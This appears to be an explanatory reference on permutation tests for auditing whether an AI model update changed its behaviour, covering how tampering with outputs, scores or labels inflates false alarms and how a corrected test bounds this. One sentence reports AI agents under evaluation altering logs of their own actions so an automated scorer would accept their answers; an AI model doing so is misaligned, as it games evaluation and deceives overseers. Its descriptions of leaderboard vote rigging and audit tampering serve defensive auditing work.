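# Permutation tests for comparing AI model versions when evaluation data may be tampered with

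## How does a permutation test compare two model versions?

An auditor can use a permutation test, a statistical method, to check whether an update changed an AI language model's behaviour. The auditor gives prompts to the old and new versions and compares their outputs. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, two batches of outputs will differ even if the model hasn't changed. To tell a real change from this noise, the auditor shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the outputs many times and checks whether the real labels give a bigger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones. If the outputs satisfy a symmetry condition called exchangeability, the auditor will wrongly report a change no more often than a rate chosen in advance, commonly 5%.

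SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor for their AI models by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An audit of a single version can quickly go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models choose which startups to fund, and repeated the experiment a year later. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under its old name. Its bias pattern had changed significantly, with its preference for founders from elite universities shrinking to about four fifths of its earlier size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes.

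Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe two people who might need the comparison: a developer who keeps training a model that has already passed its safety evaluation, and a regulator who certified a model and can now reach it only through an API, the interface that lets outside software send prompts to a provider's servers. Both can make the comparison without seeing inside the model, but they need outputs and usually a scoring rule that turns each output into a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score.

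### The hypothesis and the two errors

A version sample is the set of outputs collected from one version, or their scores. The old version's outputs follow a probability distribution P, and the new version's follow Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. A test statistic is a single number, computed from the two version samples, that tends to be large when P and Q differ. The auditor reports a difference if the statistic is large enough, and can err by reporting a difference when P = Q or by failing to report one when P and Q differ.

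A test raises a false alarm, or type I error, when it reports a difference between identical versions. The probability of this is the false-alarm rate. After a false alarm, the developer has to explain, delay or withdraw an update that did no harm. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a check on providers who charge by the amount of text generated, describes the risk as "falsely flagging a faithful provider" and caps it at 5%.

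Failing to report a real difference is a type II error, and power is the probability of reporting a difference that exists. Type II errors hurt users, who go on trusting a model that is no longer the one somebody checked. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that changes invisible to users can degrade performance and introduce safety risks. With a fixed number of outputs, the auditor has to trade one error against the other, since a stricter threshold leads to fewer false accusations against developers but leaves more real changes undetected.

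A permutation test deals with the first error by guarantee and leaves the second to the choice of statistic and the amount of data.

### What exchangeability means

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random observations as exchangeable if no reordering changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and some dependent observations are too. For example, suppose two yes/no observations disagree three quarters of the time, with "yes, no" as likely as "no, yes". The first observation helps predict the second, but swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution.

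In the simplest audit, the auditor draws a new prompt for each output and generates each output separately. If the versions are the same, all the outputs are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable. Altering outputs after collection or using one prompt for several outputs can break this exchangeability.

### The procedure

1. Before looking at the outputs, choose a test statistic T, a false-alarm rate α and a number of shuffles B.
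2. Compute the statistic with the true labels. Call it T₀.
3. Pool all the outputs, deal the labels "old" and "new" out again at random (keeping the number of each), and recompute the statistic. Do this B times, which gives T₁, …, T_B.
4. Compute the p-value, p = (1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T₀) / (B + 1).
5. Report a difference if p ≤ α.

*Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2025) states the same rule as a threshold. The test reports a difference if T₀ exceeds the (1 − α)-quantile of T₀, T₁, …, T_B. At α = 5%, this quantile is the smallest value that is greater than or equal to at least 95% of the B + 1 statistics.

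With very few outputs there is no need for random shuffles, because one can list every relabelling. Suppose an auditor has three harm scores per version (the numbers are this reference's own): 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the old version, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 for the new. The statistic is the new mean minus the old mean, 0.567 − 0.233 = 0.333. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores carry the label "new". These five give the largest differences:

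| Scores labelled "new" | New mean minus old mean |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.400 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 (the true labels) | 0.333 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.267 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.200 |

The other 15 relabellings give 0.133 or less. Two of the 20 relabellings, including the true one, reach 0.333, so p = 2/20 = 0.10 and the auditor does not report a difference at the 5% level. With three outputs from each version, p can never fall below 1/20, and the auditor would report a difference only if the two samples were completely separated.

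For 1,000 outputs per version the number of relabellings has about 600 digits. Hence the random shuffles.

### Why the false-alarm rate holds

The proof is based on ranks. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the outputs are exchangeable. Then, for any given pool of outputs, every way of assigning them to the "old" and "new" places was equally likely. The true labelling is therefore one random assignment, and each of the B shuffles is another random assignment of the same outputs. So T₀, the statistic from the true labelling, is no more likely than any of the shuffled statistics T₁, …, T_B to be largest, second largest, or at any other rank among the B + 1 statistics.

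p ≤ α only when at most α(B + 1) of these statistics, counting T₀ itself, are at least as large as T₀. Let k be α(B + 1) rounded down. At most k of the B + 1 statistics can rank that high, and ties can only reduce the number. Since T₀ is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that it ranks that high is at most k/(B + 1), which is at most α. With B = 999 and α = 5%, this bound is 50 in 1,000.

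The argument does not depend on the number of outputs or the shape of their distribution, and it works for any statistic fixed in advance. The test is therefore valid even with only three outputs, whereas most textbook tests rely on approximations that improve as samples grow.

The "+1" in the p-value counts the true labelling alongside the shuffled ones, and leaving it out breaks the guarantee. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) calls the uncorrected version "very dangerous" because it can give a p-value of exactly zero when nothing has changed. The problem is worst with few shuffles or a small α. With 20 shuffles and α = 5%, an auditor who omits the correction reports a difference whenever at most one shuffled statistic reaches T₀, which under the null hypothesis can happen 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. With 100 shuffles and α = 0.1%, a threshold that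 might suit someone running dozens of tests at once, the false-alarm rate can be about 1%, ten times the intended rate (both figures are this reference's own calculations).

The choice of shuffles also matters. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, after which each group holds equal numbers from both original groups. Hemerik and Goeman point out that this produces too many false alarms, even though it sounds like good experimental practice. The true labelling is not a balanced shuffle, so the test compares it with relabellings of a different kind. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives an example with four data points and a badly chosen set of shuffles, in which one can identify the original dataset from the shuffled datasets alone. The procedure above avoids this problem by drawing from all possible relabellings.

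### Two statistics: difference in means and MMD

Any statistic gives a valid test, so the auditor should choose one that will be large for the changes worth detecting. To detect an increase in unsafe answers, the natural choice is the new version's mean score minus the old version's. This makes the test one-sided, so a fall in unsafe answers never triggers a report. Taking the absolute value of the difference would make it two-sided.

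A difference in means misses any change that leaves the average alone. A new version might give more very harmful answers and more perfectly harmless ones, with the same mean as before. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compares the distributions more fully. It needs a kernel, a function k that takes two outputs and returns their similarity. In terms of the kernel, its square is

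MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(Y, Y′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2 E[k(Y, Z)],

where E means the average, Y and Y′ are two independent outputs of the old version, and Z and Z′ two of the new. The first term is how similar the old version's outputs are to one another. The second is the same for the new version. The third is how similar an old output is to a new one, and it counts twice so as to balance the other two. If the versions are identical, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. If they differ in a way the kernel picks up, outputs resemble their own version's more than the other's, and the total is positive.

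To estimate the MMD, the auditor replaces each average with the average over the pairs in the data and takes the square root. In a made-up example, the old version answers A, A, B and the new one answers A, C, C, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Counting each answer's match with itself, 5 of the 9 old–old pairs match, as do 5 of the 9 new–new pairs and 2 of the 9 old–new pairs. The estimate of MMD² is 5/9 + 5/9 − 2 × 2/9 = 2/3, so the MMD is about 0.82. The self-matches bias the estimate upward. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate of MMD² that leaves them out, but it can be negative. The upward bias doesn't invalidate a permutation test, because the shuffled values contain it too.

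The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel for numerical data, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same. If each output has a score of 0 or 1 and similarity is the product of two scores, the formula reduces to the squared difference in mean scores. The MMD is then equivalent to this section's other statistic, the difference in mean scores, except that it doesn't show which version scored higher.

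The exact-match kernel above is characteristic for text, so in principle it can detect any difference between two output distributions. But long answers almost never repeat word for word, so a small sample may contain no matches to count. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined whether companies that serve Meta's Llama models serve the published versions. The researchers got better results with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word), even though it cannot separate all distributions. In simulations with about 10 outputs per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against models that had been compressed or watermarked, though it was much weaker against the mildest compression. These simulations mostly set their thresholds by drawing fresh samples from the reference model, but shuffling, which needs no extra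 samples, showed the same trends. The researchers then applied the test to 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from Meta's release.

When the test statistic is built from pairwise similarities between outputs, the auditor must shuffle the outputs between versions and recompute the statistic from the similarities in each new grouping. Shuffling the similarities themselves between the "same version" and "different version" groups is wrong because they are correlated, so nothing guarantees that they are exchangeable, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. With 1,000 outputs per version, each output takes part in 1,999 pairs, so one unusual answer lowers many similarities at once. Shuffling the similarities separately scatters that effect across both groups, and chance variation can then look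 like a change in the model. Recomputing the statistic after shuffling the outputs takes little compute, since the similarity of any two outputs stays the same and only the group it falls in changes.

Rauba and colleagues also caution that a negative result means only that the test found no difference detectable with this similarity measure and this much data. It does not prove that the two versions are identical.

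### A running example

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 outputs from each version and scores each output 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Both versions give an unsafe answer 10% of the time, so the null hypothesis is true. The test statistic is the new version's unsafe rate minus the old version's, and the auditor runs a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. The calculations that follow are original to this report.

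Suppose the pooled data contain the expected 200 unsafe answers. Shuffling assigns about 100 of them to each label. The difference in rates has a standard deviation of about √(0.1 × 0.9 × 2/1,000) = 0.0134. In a normal distribution, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is about 0.022.

Counting whole answers gives the same figure. The difference can only move in steps of 0.002, because an unsafe answer that leaves one group joins the other. A split of 111 to 89 equals the threshold of 0.022 but does not exceed it, so the auditor reports a difference only when the split is at least 112 to 88. This happens in about 4.3% of shuffles. The rate is below 5% because, with 0/1 scores, many relabellings give exactly the same statistic. Hemerik and Goeman describe how to bring it to exactly 5% by reporting a difference with a suitable probability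 when the statistic equals the threshold, but a random number then decides some audits.

If the new version's true rate of unsafe answers rose from 10% to 13%, the same test would detect the rise in roughly two audits out of three. In the remaining audits, the test would report no difference, and users would get a model that gives 30% more unsafe answers than the old one.

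## When does tampering break the false-alarm guarantee?

A permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate if it receives the models' outputs unaltered. In a real audit, someone runs the prompts, someone else stores the outputs, and a person or another model scores them. Any of these people could alter the data before the test, and some have a reason to.

### Who would tamper, and why

A developer whose update made the model worse wants the test to find no difference. The developer could answer the auditor's prompts with the old version while claiming to serve the new one, or delete some of the unsafe answers. This kind of tampering reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false alarms.

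False alarms help anyone who gains from a reported difference. A competitor may want a certified model withdrawn, and an employee who opposes a release may want to delay it. A developer can also want a false alarm if the audit tests whether an update made the model safer, because the developer gets credit for an improvement that didn't happen.

The best-known cases of manipulated comparisons come from benchmarks and leaderboards. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks. If this happened in a comparison of two versions, the outputs labelled "new" would come from more than one model.

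Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these match-ups and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The Decoder reported that LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the claims.

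A developer can select results in this way without altering any outputs, so a limit on altered outputs does not prevent it. Suppose a developer ran a test at the 5% level on 27 separate pairs of identical versions, with fresh outputs each time, and showed the auditor only the most favourable result. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75% (this reference's own calculation). The remedy is to require the developer to disclose every test.

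Votes are easier to fake than outputs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attacker could promote a model or demote its rivals on an unprotected leaderboard with roughly a thousand votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), hundreds of votes were enough to change a model's ranking on a leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes. Both teams attacked offline copies of the leaderboard, so their results show that such attacks are possible, not that anyone has carried one out. The first team also worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences that make these attacks much more expensive.

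AI agents can also tamper with evaluation data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that AI agents under evaluation in July 2026 altered the logs of their own actions so that an automated scorer would accept their answers.

### What a tamperer can change

A contamination model specifies mathematically what a tamperer may change and what they know when they change it. Statisticians use such models to describe how much tampering a test can withstand. The three models below are ordered from the weakest tamperer to the strongest.

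Under **Huber contamination**, each observation comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution G, chosen by the tamperer, with probability ε. The data therefore follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εG. The tamperer cannot choose which good observations are replaced. In the running example, suppose ε is 2% for the new version. If all the replacements are unsafe, the version's unsafe rate rises from 10% to 11.8%. If all of them are safe, it falls only to 9.8%, because most of the outputs they replace were already safe.

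**Total variation contamination.** The tamperer can replace P with any distribution within a total variation distance of ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With ε at 2%, the tamperer can set the unsafe rate anywhere from 8% to 12%. They can now selectively remove unsafe answers, as a developer hiding a bad update would want to. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) points out that, for the same ε, this model gives the tamperer strictly more power than Huber's, although a larger ε in Huber's model can make up the difference.

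**Replacement after seeing the data.** In both models above, the tamperer chooses a distribution before the outputs exist. Schrab and Kim assume a stronger adversary, who reads all the collected outputs and then replaces up to r of them with anything. The auditor doesn't know which outputs changed, or whether any did. To withstand this adversary, the auditor must fix r, the test's tampering budget, in advance. The budget limits the total number of replacements across both versions.

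Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, call a tamperer adaptive if they see the data and oblivious if they commit before seeing it. At the same level of contamination, the adaptive tamperer is always at least as strong, since they can ignore what they have seen. Huber contamination alters a random number of outputs, which complicates the comparison with a fixed r. With 2,000 outputs and ε at 1%, it alters 20 on average, but more than 20 in about 44% of audits (this reference's own calculation).

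Researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first on a leaderboard by removing two carefully chosen user ratings out of 57,477, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The two models that traded places, both versions of GPT-4, must have been almost tied, and such a small lead would not be significant in a permutation test. But a tamperer who can see that a result is just below the significance threshold can push it over by removing a few well-chosen records.

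### How much does seeing the data help?

Whether tampering breaks the false-alarm guarantee depends on the kind of data. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) studied observations that are long lists of d numbers, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is zero in every coordinate, and the alternative is that the mean vector has Euclidean length at least α.

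Without tampering, a simple test works well with about √d/α² observations. The auditor averages the observations and reports a difference if the length of this average vector exceeds a threshold. But one altered observation can make the test give the wrong result, even if the auditor first discards every unusually long observation.

In an example with numbers chosen for this reference, a test uses 1,000 observations with 10,000 coordinates each. Under the null hypothesis, the observations point in nearly unrelated directions and mostly cancel out when added. A tamperer who has seen 999 of them can replace the last one with a vector of ordinary length that points the same way as the sum of the others. This raises the squared length of the total by about 4.5 standard deviations, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raises a false alarm more than 99% of the time. A tamperer who can't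 see the data has to guess where the sum will point, so replacing one observation barely changes the squared length.

More careful tests can withstand both tamperers if they have enough data. Canonne and colleagues worked out how much the best possible test needs. When d is very large compared with 1/α and 1/ε, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

- dε³/α⁴ observations against a tamperer who commits in advance;
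- dε²/α⁴ observations against a tamperer who sees the data.

If the tamperer controls a fraction ε of the observations, the auditor needs 1/ε times as much data to withstand a tamperer who has seen the rest of the observations as to withstand one who hasn't. When the tamperer controls 1%, that is roughly a hundred times as much data.

This result surprised the field because in many related problems, such as estimating a mean instead of testing it, seeing the data gives a tamperer no such advantage. However, the test that needs less data against an oblivious tamperer takes too long to compute. Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that any fast test for this problem needs about dε²/α⁴ observations against either tamperer. An auditor who has to use a fast test therefore needs little extra data to guard against a tamperer who sees the data.

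An audit comes close to this setting if it turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. If the audit instead scores each answer 0 or 1, there are no hidden directions to exploit, and seeing the scores only helps the tamperer avoid wasting changes on answers that were already unsafe.

### Tampering that ignores the labels

Some tampering leaves the false-alarm rate untouched, however many outputs it alters. What matters is whether the tamperer treats the two versions differently.

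Let X be the pool of untampered outputs, with the old version's outputs in the first half of the places and the new version's in the second. For any reordering π, let X^π be the reordered pool. A tampering rule A turns X into A(X). The rule is label-blind if it treats every place alike, so that tampering with a reordered pool gives the same result as tampering first and reordering afterwards:

A(X^π) = A(X)^π.

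A rule that marks the 50 longest answers unsafe is label-blind, assuming no ties in length, whereas one that marks 50 of the new version's answers unsafe depends on the version labels.

Now suppose the two versions are the same, so that X is exchangeable.

1. By exchangeability, X^π has the same joint distribution as X.
2. The same rule applied to two pools with the same distribution gives results with the same distribution. So A(X^π) has the same distribution as A(X).
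3. The rule is label-blind, so A(X^π) is A(X)^π. Therefore A(X)^π has the same distribution as A(X).

Step 3 means that the tampered pool is exchangeable. The proof of the false-alarm rate requires only exchangeability, so the ordinary permutation test still raises false alarms at most 5% of the time. The argument also holds for rules that make random choices, as long as those choices don't depend on the labels. It holds for Huber contamination too if ε and G are the same for both versions, because all the outputs are then independent draws from one mixture.

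Tampering can therefore raise the false-alarm rate only if it depends on the labels. Not all label-dependent tampering raises it. For example, a developer who deletes the new version's unsafe answers makes a report of increased harm less likely, whether or not the model changed.

Label-blind tampering can still hide a real change. Suppose the true unsafe rate rose from 10% to 13%, and someone marks 100 randomly chosen unsafe answers as safe without knowing which version they came from. This tampering lowers the test's power from about 68% to about 46% (this reference's own calculation).

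### Hiding the labels

An auditor can make tampering label-blind by keeping the labels from everyone who stores, cleans or scores the outputs. Before handing the outputs over, the auditor removes the labels and puts the pool in random order. Even a rule such as "alter the first 20 in the file" then doesn't break the guarantee, because an output's position doesn't depend on its version. File names, timestamps and account numbers can reveal the label, so the auditor must remove those too. Whoever keeps the list that links outputs to versions should not be able to edit the outputs or scores.

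The text of an answer could also reveal which model wrote it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the attacker identifies, with more than 95% accuracy, which model wrote an anonymous reply and then votes accordingly. If the two versions are identical, the text contains no information about the label, so a tamperer who uses only the text is following a label-blind rule.

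Tampering can break the guarantee when an update changes a model's style but not its safety. An auditor who compares only unsafe rates would want such an update to pass, and the untampered scores are exchangeable. But a scorer who recognises the new style can mark that version more harshly. If the scorer guesses the version correctly 95% of the time and marks 20 safe answers unsafe, about 19 will come from the new version and one from the old. In the running example, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 35% (this reference's own calculation). Two versions of one model are probably harder to tell apart than models from different companies, so 95% may be too high for most audits. An automatic scorer that applies a fixed rule to each answer would prevent this, provided nobody can edit its scores afterwards.

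Hiding labels doesn't help against people who know them from the start. If the developer generates the outputs and sends them to the auditor, the developer can tamper with them before the auditor removes the labels. An auditor who collects outputs through the API avoids this, but the provider may still recognise the auditor's account or prompts and respond with a different model.

### How much damage can a few altered outputs do?

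In the running example, suppose an insider who knows the labels changes 20 of the new version's 1,000 outputs from safe to unsafe. All the calculations that follow were done for this report.

On average, the new version now has 120 unsafe outputs and the old version 100, so the difference in rates is centred on 0.020 instead of zero. Shuffling spreads all 220 unsafe outputs, including the altered ones, evenly between the two groups, so the threshold rises only from 0.022 to 0.023. A false alarm now requires the difference to land just 0.003 above its average by chance, compared with 0.022 before the tampering. Since the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0134, this happens in about 41% of audits.

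| Safe outputs of the new version turned unsafe | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 30 | 69% |
| 50 | 97% |

These figures use a normal approximation, which ignores that the difference changes only by whole answers. Accounting for this lowers the figures by up to about three percentage points.

The false-alarm rate depends somewhat on the insider's method. If the insider overwrites 20 of the new version's outputs without looking at the scores, about two of them will already have been unsafe, and the rate is about 36% instead of 41%. If the insider swaps the version labels of ten unsafe old outputs and ten safe new ones, which also changes 20 records, the rate is about 44%. The swap doesn't alter any text or score, so an auditor couldn't detect it by inspecting those alone and would need a separate record of which version gave which answer.

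Collecting more data makes the problem worse if the tamperer controls a fixed share of it. Suppose they turn 1% of the new version's outputs from safe to unsafe:

| Outputs per version | Altered outputs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |

This is because chance differences grow more slowly than the sample. With n outputs per version, the gap between the two counts of unsafe answers has a standard deviation of √(2n × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.42√n. The test reports a difference when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 0.70√n answers. Each altered output adds one answer to the gap. A tamperer who alters 0.70√n outputs moves the average gap up to the threshold, and the test raises a false alarm in nearly half of such audits. Altering twice as many outputs raises the false-alarm rate above 90%.

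With 1,000 outputs per version, 0.70√n is 22 outputs, or 2.2% of the new version's sample. With 100,000, it is 221 outputs, or 0.22%. Auditors collect larger samples to detect smaller changes, and 100,000 outputs per version are enough to detect a rise of one percentage point almost every time. The permutation test cannot distinguish a rise caused by the update from one that someone added to the data afterwards.

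## How can the permutation test be corrected for tampering?

An auditor who suspects tampering can require a larger difference between the versions before reporting one. Schrab and Kim's corrected permutation test, the DC (for "data corruption") test, does this by adding a margin to the ordinary threshold. The margin accounts for the most harmful alteration of any r outputs, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below α unless someone has altered more than r of them.

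### The procedure

1. Before looking at the outputs, choose the statistic T, the false-alarm rate α, the number of shuffles B and the tampering budget r.
2. Work out the sensitivity Δ, the most that changing one output can move T under any shuffling.
3. Compute T₀ with the true labels and T₁, …, T_B with shuffled labels.
4. Find q, the (1 − α)-quantile of T₀, T₁, …, T_B.
5. Report a difference only if T₀ > q + 2rΔ.

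The correction takes almost no extra computation, because Δ usually comes from a formula. With r = 0 the procedure is the ordinary permutation test. An auditor who prefers a p-value can get one by counting the shuffled statistics that reach T₀ − 2rΔ instead of those that reach T₀:

p = (1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T₀ − 2rΔ) / (B + 1).

The limit r covers both versions together, so 12 alterations in the old version's sample and 8 in the new one's reach a limit of 20. The auditor has to choose r before seeing the result, because anyone who chooses it afterward can lower it until the test detects a difference.

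Δ is the largest possible value of |T(X^π) − T(Y^π)|, where X and Y are any two pools of outputs that differ in one place and π is any reordering. The reorderings matter when the two samples differ in size. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 outputs from the old model and 500 from the new one, with scores between 0 and 1. Altering one of the old model's outputs moves the observed difference in means by at most 1/1,000. But a shuffle can put that output in the smaller group, where altering it moves the difference by up to 1/500, so Δ is 1/500.

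### Why the correction works

The proof compares the statistics from the tampered outputs with those the auditor would have computed from the clean outputs, using the same shuffles. Let U₀, U₁, …, U_B be the clean statistics and q* their (1 − α)-quantile.

1. Each altered output moves a statistic by at most Δ, so r altered outputs move it by at most rΔ. Every Uᵢ therefore lies within rΔ of the corresponding Tᵢ.
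2. If every number in a list moves by at most rΔ, the list's quantile also moves by at most rΔ. So q* ≤ q + rΔ.
3. Suppose the corrected test reports a difference, which means that T₀ > q + 2rΔ. Then U₀ ≥ T₀ − rΔ > q + rΔ ≥ q*.

So whenever the corrected test reports a difference on the tampered outputs, the ordinary test would have reported one on the clean outputs. If the versions are the same, the ordinary test reports a difference on the clean outputs with probability at most α, so the corrected test also reports one with probability at most α.

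The margin contains rΔ twice because tampering can raise the observed statistic by rΔ and lower the quantile by rΔ. For example, suppose r = 20 and Δ = 0.001, so rΔ = 0.02, and the auditor observes a difference of 0.065 and a quantile of 0.023. The clean difference was at least 0.045 and the clean quantile at most 0.043, so the clean data would have passed the ordinary threshold too.

The argument holds however the tamperer chose the outputs, including when they had read every answer and knew every label. They could even know the auditor's shuffles in advance, as long as the auditor drew them without regard to the outputs. Like the ordinary guarantee, the argument holds for any number of outputs.

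The proof assumes that the clean outputs were exchangeable when the versions are the same. If they weren't, no choice of r is guaranteed to correct the test.

The correction also assumes that the tamperer replaced outputs rather than deleting them. If an auditor planned for 1,000 outputs per version but received only 995 from one, they can fill the five gaps with any scores and count them towards r. The filled-in sample then differs from the clean one in at most r places, as the proof requires.

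Under Huber contamination, the number of altered outputs can exceed r by chance, so the false-alarm rate is at most α plus the probability that this happens. With 2,000 outputs, ε at 1% and α at 5%, setting r to 30 makes that probability about 1% and the false-alarm rate at most about 6% (this reference's own calculation).

Tampering that changes every output slightly is harder to correct for, because Schrab and Kim's budget counts altered outputs and ignores the size of the alterations. If a scorer adds 0.01 to each of the new version's 1,000 harm scores, all 1,000 outputs count as altered, far more than any usable budget, although the mean moves only as much as if ten scores had changed from 0 to 1. For a difference in means, the margin can instead be based on the total change in the scores. If the scorer changed all the scores by a total of at most s, each statistic moves by at most s/n,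 where n is the size of the smaller sample. The same proof then works with a margin of 2s/n, which is 0.02 in this example (this reference's own extension). Liu and Briol (2024) study a related problem, in which the data come from a mild distortion of the distribution the tester has in mind.

### How sensitive are the two statistics?

For a difference in mean scores, the sensitivity is Δ = 1/n, where n is again the size of the smaller sample. If scores lie between 0 and 1, changing one score moves its group's mean by at most 1 divided by the group's size and leaves the other group's mean the same.

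For the MMD, it helps to think of each output x as a vector φ(x), chosen so that the similarity k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The estimated MMD is then the distance between the average vector of the old outputs and the average vector of the new ones. Replacing x with x′ moves one of these averages by (φ(x′) − φ(x))/n or less. The length of φ(x′) − φ(x) is

√(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

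If all similarities lie between 0 and K, this is at most √(2K). Moving one end of a line changes its length by at most the distance that end moves, so Δ is at most √(2K)/n. For a Gaussian kernel, K is 1. *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (Kim and Schrab, 2023) proves this bound and shows that it can't be improved for popular kernels.

The bound applies to the MMD estimate that includes each output's comparison with itself. Kim and Schrab found that the unbiased estimate of MMD², which omits these comparisons, is more sensitive to tampering. Because this estimate can be negative, the auditor can't always take its square root, so the test has to use MMD² itself. One altered output can change an estimate of MMD² by an amount proportional to 1/n, which is also the scale of the estimate's chance variation when the versions are the same. The chance variation of the MMD is proportional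 to 1/√n, so one altered output has a comparatively small effect in a large sample.

The MMD version of the corrected test can never report a difference once r reaches n/2. With similarities between 0 and K, the first two averages in the formula for MMD² are at most K each and the third is at least 0, so the MMD is at most √(2K). At r = n/2 the margin is

2 × (n/2) × √(2K)/n = √(2K).

When the tampering budget r is half the number of outputs per version, n, the test cannot detect any change, because the observed MMD would have to exceed its maximum possible value. The same limit applies to the absolute difference in mean scores. This difference is at most 1, and its margin reaches 1 when r = n/2. An auditor with 1,000 outputs per version therefore has to keep r below 500, and in practice far below it, because the test misses more real changes as r grows.

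### Scores without an upper limit

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether an update made the model's answers longer. If length has no upper limit, a tamperer can raise the mean length by any amount by replacing one answer with a long enough one. The sensitivity and the margin are then both infinite.

The simplest remedy is to clip the scores. If the auditor counts every answer longer than 2,000 tokens as exactly 2,000, one answer can move the mean by at most 2,000/n. A lower cap reduces this maximum effect but hides changes among the longest answers.

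The auditor should set the cap before seeing the data. If the cap is computed from the sample, as the 99th percentile of length, for example, altering one output could shift the cap and change the clipped lengths of several others. The formula for Δ would then no longer hold.

Another option is a statistic that is bounded however long the answers are, such as the Kolmogorov distance. This is the largest difference, over all x, between the two versions' shares of answers that are no longer than x tokens. Kim and Schrab list it among the statistics with finite sensitivity, since altering one answer changes a share by at most 1/n, even if the altered answer is a million tokens long.

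The margins below are for 1,000 outputs per version and r = 20.

| Statistic | Sensitivity Δ | Margin 2rΔ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores between 0 and 1 | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| Difference in mean length, clipped at 2,000 tokens | 2 tokens | 80 tokens |
| Kolmogorov distance between lengths | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 0.0014 | 0.057 |

### The running example with a budget of 20

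The calculations in this part are original to this reference. With 1,000 outputs per version and r = 20, the margin of 0.040 raises the threshold from about 0.022 to about 0.062. If the pool contains 200 unsafe answers, the auditor reports a difference only when at least 132 of them came from the new version, compared with at least 112 under the ordinary test.

Now suppose the insider from the previous section turns some of the new version's safe outputs unsafe, although the two versions are the same.

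| Outputs altered | False-alarm rate, ordinary test | False-alarm rate, corrected test (r = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | below 0.001% |
| 20 | 41% | 0.07% |
| 40 | 88% | 4% |
| 60 | nearly 100% | 36% |
| 80 | nearly 100% | 86% |

Within the budget, the false-alarm rate is much lower than the guaranteed limit of 5%. The margin allows for tampering to both raise the observed difference by 0.020 and lower the quantile by 0.020. Here, altering 20 outputs can raise the difference that much but can't lower the quantile that much, because the quantile depends only on how many unsafe answers are in the pool. The insider's best plan is to change 20 of the old version's unsafe answers to safe ones, which lowers the quantile by about 0.001 and gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

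Schrab and Kim expect the false-alarm rate to reach α under the most severe tampering possible. When the test statistic is a difference in unsafe rates, however, the false-alarm rate stays well below α even under that tampering. Nearly half of the margin is unnecessary for this statistic and is included because the proof has to cover every statistic.

The surplus also explains why the test withstands this particular insider until they have altered about 40 outputs. An auditor shouldn't rely on that, because the guarantee covers at most 20 altered outputs. Beyond that budget, the false-alarm rate climbs as it did for the ordinary test, but after more alterations.

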